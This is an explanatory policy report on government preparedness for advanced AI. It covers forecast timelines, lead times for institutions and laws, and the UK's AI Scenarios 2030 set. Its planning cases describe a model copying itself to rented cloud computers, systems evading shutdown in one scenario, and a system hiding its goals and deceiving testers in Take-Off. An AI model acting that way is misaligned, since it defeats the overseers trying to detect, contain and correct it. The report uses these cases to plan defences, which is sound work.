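# How governments can prepare for advanced AI under short, medium and long timelines

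## What does it mean to prepare for advanced AI by scenario?

Scenario planning for advanced AI means testing a government's plans against several coherent accounts of the future rather than a single forecast. Planners can use a scenario to find a plan's weak points without believing that the scenario will happen. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or outperform skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Other writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI" for related ideas, and their definitions differ.

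Planning is difficult because nobody knows the timeline, meaning the time from now until advanced AI arrives. Counting from December 2026, a short timeline is up to three years, a medium one is three to ten years, and a long one is more than ten years or a lasting plateau. Planners also have to consider lead time, which is the time between a government's decision to build something and the day it works. Lead times in civil protection can be long. The UK adopted a Biological Security Strategy in 2023, and departments expect to finish its medium-term commitments by 2028, according to the trade publication Defence Online (2026). If a government began a five-year programme for AI today, the programme would be working in late 2031, two years after the last date on a short timeline.

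A government can safely wait for clearer evidence only on measures that take less time to prepare than the warning would allow. If clear signs came eighteen months before advanced AI, a ministry could still hire a testing team that takes a year to assemble, but it would be too late to start on a law that takes three years. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the centre on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American research institute, describes a common finding of the centre's work, that a state must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. RAND also asks which "no regret" investments would benefit a society whether or not a new risk appears. A no-regret investment is worthwhile in every scenario considered, while a low-regret one loses only a little in the scenarios where it isn't.

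### Two ways to plan

Governments generally plan for emergencies by ranking risks according to likelihood and impact, then preparing for the ones at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this method "predict-then-act". In Britain, each risk belongs to one department, which estimates the chance that it will happen in the next two to five years and the damage it would do (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). Planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible form of the event. The full assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version of it as the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026).

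Preparing for a specific scenario is a sensible way to spend money on floods, which have long records. It works badly when the actual event differs from the one planned for. An influenza pandemic topped the British list of risks from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recall, and the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread that defined Covid-19. The Cabinet Office concedes that it had based its worst case on influenza, and says that it now plans for all five routes of transmission.

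AI makes this problem worse because planners face deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the full range of outcomes. Mengesha and colleagues point to expert timelines that differ by orders of magnitude. They also object that the British assessment looks only two years ahead, citing publications from 2018 and 2021. That objection is now weaker, because the Cabinet Office's current figure of two to five years is long enough to cover a short timeline. Their objection about likelihood is stronger. They say the assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials judge rarer than once in 100,000 years, while some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above that threshold. Officials have little basis for deciding whether these risks are likely enough to include, because there is no historical record to consult.

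How a government classifies a risk matters as much as the numbers attached to it. The UK Government (2025) calls a risk chronic when it gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and acute when it may require an emergency response. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next risk register would include loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond its operators' power to direct or stop it. The minister answered that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's list of changes to the 2026 register has several entries on cyber attack and digital failure but none on loss of control.

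Mengesha and colleagues call the alternative "monitor-and-adapt". The state works out which capabilities it would need in each of many possible futures, builds the ones that recur, and revises the plan as evidence comes in. The approach developed in the 2000s and has shaped American defence planning and Dutch flood protection. Officials use signposts and triggers to decide when to revise the plan. A signpost is an indicator they track, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, and a trigger is the value of that indicator at which an agreed action starts. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already use a version of this in their voluntary "if-then" commitments, under which a company applies a given safeguard if a model shows a given dangerous ability.

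The UK Government plans for specific scenarios, but it also builds general tools for all hazards because it accepts that it "cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold". Its National Capabilities Assessment reviews what the state can do in an emergency. In 2026 the assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge its conclusions. However, it measures preparedness against reasonable worst cases that the government has already written down. If nobody has written one for an AI emergency, the assessment can miss that gap.

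Monitor-and-adapt still relies on prediction, because somebody has to choose the scenarios, and that choice is an implicit forecast. When the United States drew up fifteen national planning scenarios in the 2000s, twelve concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting unless explicit weights are assigned. They also leave open when a government should fund measures that can wait. The approach does offer some protection against wrong probabilities, since a capability that serves ten scenarios remains useful even if two of them prove unrealistic.

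### A model copies itself to rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the two kinds of planning differ. In it, an unreleased model at a frontier developer copies its own files to rented cloud computers and keeps running there.

A planner who starts with prediction must estimate how likely an event is. One panel might put the chance at one in fifty over the next five years and another at one in a million, and neither could show the other was wrong. The event's priority, and therefore its funding, would depend on which panel's estimate the planner used.

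The other planner supposes that the incident happened this morning and asks who would notice. It would probably be the developer's own staff, or the cloud company if the account looked odd, rather than the government. American agencies have issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that these practices, which include telling the government, are voluntary. California has had a law with reporting duties since January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues observe, however, that a duty to report assumes there is an office able to trace, contain and repair what the company reports.

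The next question is which part of government is responsible. In Britain, the science department has loss of control on its register. But an unauthorised program on commercial servers also looks like a cyber incident, which would bring in the National Cyber Security Centre, and if the servers are abroad, the foreign ministry could claim responsibility too. For the most serious risks, the Cabinet Office takes a leading role alongside the responsible department. An official could defend any of these answers, which would be a problem if the question were still unsettled on the day of an incident.

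The last question is which law applies. Stopping the model might take one legal power to demand records from the cloud company and another to order a shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute is the government body with the most expertise on such a model. It has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026). The rules may change. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ministers plan to amend legislation and introduce new incident response for AI security threats.

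None of these answers depends on how likely the scenario is. Most of the gaps would be the same if a thief had taken the model and rented the computers himself, so closing them helps in more than one scenario.

### What a state can do, and what it has

AI researchers and emergency planners use the word "capability" to mean different things. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A state capability is one thing a government can do to one target, such as ordering a data centre to stop a workload. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 state capabilities, each written as a pair of function and target.

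State capacity is the staff, money, knowledge and authority that a government actually has, as distinct from the capabilities it needs. Two countries may both need the capability to cut off a model's computing power, but only one may have the capacity to do it, perhaps because the computers are in its territory. A statute supplies authority, but the government still can't use it if no official can tell which machines to switch off.

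Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios to see whether governments could improvise them, and judged that all but one would need preparation beforehand. The evidence is thin because the researchers did the rating themselves and no capability had more than two ratings, and they say they hold the results lightly. However, the exercise assumed a generally competent government, so a weak one would probably do worse. The result does at least fit RAND's finding about lead times.

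Preparation here covers evaluation, governance institutions, and continuity and resilience. Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Governance institutions are the offices and legal powers through which a state acts on what it learns. Resilience is the ability to anticipate, absorb, respond to and recover from disruption (the UK Government's definition also covers assessment, prevention and mitigation). Continuity planning means arranging in advance how essential functions will continue when a system they rely on fails. These areas depend on one another, since a test result is little use to a state with no power to act on it, and hospitals still need a fallback if the tests miss something.

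Other bodies that do this work have tended to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful models before release, and it studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

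Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the government has adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and assesses the safety of new AI systems on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The article also cites two unnamed former officials who say its staff now report informally to the White House.

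The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the legal obligations that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice to help developers meet these obligations.

### AI at the end of 2026

From a security ministry's point of view, current AI systems are strongest at attacking and repairing software. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority judged that frontier models could already do more cyber work than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. In October, organisations around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These skills also spread quickly.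 The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a safeguard that binds only the leading companies may be effective for only months. Being able to carry out cyber attacks is still far from being able to do most cognitive tasks, and none of this evidence shows when advanced AI will arrive.

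The prospect of AI systems that build their successors made preparation a matter for heads of government. The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on this in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In extracts published in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they call themselves "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. They also see no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that November had brought more AI-assisted cyber attacks than the previous six months combined. He said AI appeared to have helped in one that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, though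 the investigation was still open when he spoke. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November of that year, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for it. By then, eleven months of a short timeline, which lasts at most thirty-six, will have passed.

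## How far apart are the timelines, and what does each leave time to build?

Forecasts published in 2026 put advanced AI anywhere between next year and the second half of the century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which revises its forecasts every few months. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median date is the one by which a forecaster gives the event even odds. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

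By November the group expected a bigger advance, and expected it sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

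A standing panel of experts gives much later dates. It had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's median date for AGI as 2050. "Superforecasters", people with strong records on other prediction questions, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. Without that assumption, the chance would reach 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

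*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects forecast dates from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, and from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. OpenAI has set itself a target for an automated AI researcher (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg has since raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reports.

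| Forecaster | When, and who answered | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Company target, reported November 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Spring 2026, Kokotajlo alone | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026, one person | Human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
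| Metaculus | Early 2026, open crowd | AGI under the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts | 2023, thousands of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026, expert panel | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023, same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

### Different events under one name

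Much of the spread comes from the third column. The first three rows concern programming and research inside an AI company. A system could pass all three tests and still be poor at law or teaching, so passing them would not amount to advanced AI. Many forecasters, however, expect advanced AI to follow quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. Matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks is easier than that, so the same experts would presumably expect it before 2050. A developer could also use a system privately for months before it met the definition, which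 would matter to a security ministry.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast date by decades. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, which counts against Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the 2116 date is so late because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Taken literally, the two medians mean that machines could do every task 69 years before they could do every job. That is hard to believe and suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. The results also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each respondent's answers and decide how to combine the curves.

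Of 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026, 22 per cent said that AGI already exists and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this makes it unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

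### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The forecasts for 2027 depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. In November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave outsiders a rare look at the loop's strength at Anthropic, a frontier developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

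Lifland and colleagues say this assessment is the biggest single reason for their new dates. They take it to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that pace less than a 4 per cent chance. The surprise is a reason to expect shorter timelines, but also to trust the model less. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new pace, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

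The estimate of the pace is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it would be making progress about 1.3 times as fast, not 1.7. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

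Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would show other developers how to speed up. Public data are a poor substitute because, as the blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and its pace otherwise stayed the same. A government without access to unreleased models might therefore learn of an acceleration months late.

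November's shorter forecasts also shouldn't be treated as independent. Many of them respond to the same METR assessment, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who fear extreme risks from AI as a small world. These people don't all agree, either. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi also expects fast progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

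### How far does the task-length trend reach?

METR also publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the "50 per cent time horizon". This is the length of software task that a system completes successfully half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates, including the one in the AI Futures Project's spring update, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

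A horizon that is H today and doubles every d months will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 9.3 more doublings. AI systems would therefore manage year-long tasks in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in late 2031 if it doubles every seven. This three-month difference in doubling time moves the result from a short timeline to a medium one.

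The choice of tasks matters about as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's figure, the 50 per cent horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks with easy-to-check results and two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies. That gap is more than five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate.

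In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks the trend is badly misleading about real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam says this gap is growing every month, whereas Redwood Research estimates that the somewhat different gap it describes is not growing quickly. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the disagreement, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures.

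Even if the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete were undisputed, a forecast would need to specify what length corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, although the evidence for that speedup comes partly from the programmers' own reports.

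### From the laboratory to the economy

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with a given ability exists, people deploy it widely, and then it measurably changes the economy or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so forecasts of AGI by 2030 and of no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

The third stage has often come slowly. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up takes far less work than reorganising a business. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. A study of Danish workers found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. These results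 are weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, and weaker still about systems that could help with their own adoption.

The gap between the stages gives some ministries more time than others. A labour ministry can watch employment figures and adjust, but a cyber agency can't wait for widespread adoption because a dangerous ability matters as soon as a single company or thief has it.

### How much can planners rely on the forecasts?

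Forecasts are most reliable on questions that are precise, near and similar to ones people have answered before, and AGI is none of these. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has a good record on short-range questions but that this may not carry over to unprecedented events. AI experts have no record on AGI, and one analysis of a small dataset found that forecasters tend to put it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast. Models based on computing power at least have explicit assumptions, but small changes to those assumptions can move the result by decades. Company leaders have money at stake, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. It is also uncertain how much he has revised his forecast, because outlets disagree about his earlier figures, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon':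 AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes.

The review has weaknesses. Language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers then checked, and it describes "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, once as outperforming people at every task and once as doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Its strongest finding is that surveys, crowd forecasts and computing models have all moved toward earlier dates. The Metaculus median, for example, moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in six years.

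Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were much too slow, AI experts were too slow and company leaders were slightly too fast. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the best AI model's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos was within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has passed independent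 technical checks, though the institute that awards the prize has not yet accepted it.

This is good evidence that expert panels have underestimated the pace of AI progress in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about jobs where answers are hard to check, which make up much of "most cognitive tasks".

### Three bands

The short-timeline band ends in December 2029 and the medium band in December 2036. The long band allows for a lasting plateau, which Sarma and colleagues say could have several causes, such as technical limits, shortages of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash.

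The bands are a convenience, and nothing in the evidence makes 2029 or 2036 a turning point. They are also not equally likely. Lifland and colleagues think advanced AI will most probably arrive in the short band, while the Metaculus date falls in the medium one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives less than a 20 per cent chance that AGI, under the institute's strict definition, will arrive before the long band begins. Governments can also change the timeline themselves, since the forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

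### What a government could finish in time

The table below is based on work starting in December 2026. "Yes" means the work would be finished before the band begins. "Maybe" means it would be finished during the band, so advanced AI might come first. "No" means it would still be unfinished when the band ends. Nothing is marked "yes" in the short band because that band has already begun.

| Task | Duration | Basis | Finished | Short | Medium | Long |
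|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess one developer from inside, with staff and access in place | 11 weeks | Documented: METR at Anthropic, 2026 | March 2027 | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Found an evaluation institute | About 6 months | Documented: UK, April to November 2023 | June 2027 | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Agree a narrow treaty on warning other countries | 6 months | Documented: nuclear accidents, 1986 | June 2027 | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
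| Pass and apply a state law | About 1 year | Documented: California, 2025 | December 2027 | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain engineers as evaluators | 1 to 2 years | Estimate | 2027 to 2028 | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Build a secure test site | 2 to 4 years | Estimate | 2028 to 2030 | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Pass and apply a law across many countries | 4 years 4 months | Documented: EU AI Act, April 2021 to August 2025 | April 2031 | No | Maybe | Yes |
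| Train new specialists to doctoral level | 4 to 6 years | Estimate | 2030 to 2032 | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Agree an arms-control treaty with inspections | 17 years | Documented: chemical weapons, 1980 to 1997 | 2043 | No | No | Maybe |

Each documented duration comes from a single case, and some make governments look faster than they were. The British figure runs from the announcement of a taskforce to its relaunch as an institute, which was still well short of having a full testing programme. California's law took a year, or almost two counting from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU figure ends when the first duties on general-purpose models took effect, though other parts of the act had yet to do so. The treaty on nuclear accidents came into force six months after the Chernobyl disaster, which had removed most of the reasons for delay.

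The three estimates are even less certain. The estimate for doctoral training is based on the usual length of a degree. The test-site estimate is an assumption about how long procurement, construction and security clearance will take, and a ministry should replace it with figures from its own builders.

Tasks that depend on each other take longer than the table implies. A government that founded an institute, then drafted a law on the institute's advice, then built a test site under the new law would need between three and a half and five and a half years. Doing all three at once would take two to four years, but the government might build the wrong site.

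One of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations puts a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027. A government starting now could finish three of the nine tasks by then: the institute, the treaty on warnings and the inside assessment. The assessment also needs a company willing to give assessors access. METR, for example, had access to Anthropic only by invitation.

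## Which scenarios have governments and institutes written?

The most detailed official set of scenarios is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science. The office, which advises ministers on science, wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science department so that all ministries could plan against the same futures. The scenarios describe the world in 2030 and focus on the consequences for Britain. Institutes in Canada, Europe and the United States have also written sets of scenarios.

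### How Britain built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science began work on *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) in 2023, moving quickly to have something ready for that November's AI Safety Summit. The report did not become public until April 2025.

Staff and outside experts, more than 70 of whom contributed, started with 27 open questions about AI's future. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", which are highly important factors nobody can predict with confidence: what AI can do, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

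Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. Staff compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations whose outcomes could not plausibly occur together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Because they did not vote on likelihood, a policy that works in four of the five scenarios doesn't necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of working.

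The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because the office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. The office also moved shortages of computing power and data into the capability category, rewrote the evidence and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026.

The office revised its existing set of scenarios. It does not describe a new round of elimination and voting on the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales would allow. Four of the five scenarios have a close predecessor. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new and makes the set more balanced, since the first edition deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

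### Three speeds and five futures

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the slowest, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, and completes tasks in those fields that would take a person days. In other fields, it works like a competent assistant. It struggles with open-ended tasks and original ideas, and people still have to step in occasionally.

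On the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It needs high-level direction but can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It also automates much of AI research, although shortages of computing power and good data reduce the gains.

In the fastest trajectory, which has no such constraint, AI systems improve their successors, outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and learn continuously. They also coordinate with one another faster than people can supervise them.

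| Scenario | Capability | Model access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for model access means that many developers compete and powerful models are cheap and widely available. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 here instead of a 3.)

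Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 hurts start-ups, businesses adopt AI about as gradually as factories adopted electricity, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Both businesses and criminals benefit, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

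Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI, but unemployment is stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because of laws and partly because computing power is scarce. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all the market, firms replace staff quickly, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. A labour ministry could learn more from comparing these two scenarios than from a forecast of when AI will reach a given level.

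Take-Off has no such counterpart. It combines the most capable AI with the worst security and the least cooperation, as the United States and China race each other and a leading system hides the goals it acquired in training. A planner therefore can't tell which problems come from the speed of progress and which from the failure of control. In its comparison with the 2023 set, the office gives Take-Off's predecessor a safety score of 4. It lowered the score to 1 when it merged in themes from another scenario, and so lost the chance to test plans against a future in which AI is very capable and reasonably safe.

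### One policy in five futures

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five scenarios. In shock testing, they ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. In one of the office's examples, safety checks fail because an AI system has become too general to evaluate in all its uses.

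The first edition has a grid of four questions for stress-testing a policy. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government would need to do differently now.

Suppose Parliament is considering a law that would make AI companies give the AI Security Institute access to their most capable models before offering them in Britain, so that the institute can find dangerous abilities before attackers can use them. The answers below are illustrative judgements based on the narratives, and another team could reasonably disagree with some of them.

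| Scenario | Help or hindrance | Result in 2030 | Who gains or loses | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI improves slowly, so testers can keep up | Modest success | Users gain a little; small developers bear costs | Keep the tests cheap |
| Open Frontier | Many developers are abroad, and anyone can remove a model's safeguards | Failure | Attackers gain; companies that comply lose customers | Prepare to test downloadable models without permission |
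| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards | Success | Hospitals and other users get safer AI | Design tests that allies will accept |
| Transformation Economy | Britain depends on two American companies | Uncertain | British firms lose if the companies withhold models | Negotiate access with Washington |
| Take-Off | Britain sees models late, and the leading one deceives its testers | Failure | The public gets false reassurance | Seek earlier access and better ways to detect deception |

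In Open Frontier, the law fails because a company with no British office can publish its model online for anyone to download. The institute could still download and test the model, but attackers would already have it.

In Take-Off, an American partnership between government and industry controls the best models. The US government gets them first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. British testers would have several months to test a model before its public release, but by then it might already be running critical systems in the United States. A system that hides its goals might pass the tests, and a pass could persuade British ministries to trust it.

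The law fails in the two scenarios with the lowest security scores, where Britain would need it most, but it would help in at least two others. The testers would be useful in all five, although in Take-Off only if they could examine the model early enough. A ministry could start hiring them before Parliament had settled the law.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios on a larger scale. It assumed that AI would be highly capable because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. It therefore chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This is a sensible way to study the effects of advanced AI, but it can't show whether a health plan would still work if AI progress slowed. If hospitals stopped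 training some staff because they expected AI to do the work, under Slow Burn they could have neither the staff nor AI capable of replacing them.

### Where the scenarios fall on the three timelines

The office does not sort its scenarios by when advanced AI arrives. The table below is an interpretation, based on whether the AI in each narrative, including its brief outlook to 2040, matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks.

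| Scenario | Band | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take-Off | Short | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |
| Transformation Economy | Medium, near the start | AI matches average people from 2029, and full automation of AI research may be close |
| Augmented Growth | Medium | AI matches average people by 2030, but gains from automating research are shrinking |
| Open Frontier | Medium or long | AI is still behind skilled people in 2030 but could transform the economy during the 2030s |
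| Slow Burn | Long | Further progress probably needs a new kind of AI design, though a breakthrough could come suddenly |

The two middle scenarios are hard to classify. Matching an average person is a lower standard than matching a skilled one, but AI that can do most remote work might meet both. If it does, Transformation Economy would move into the short band and Augmented Growth would be on the border.

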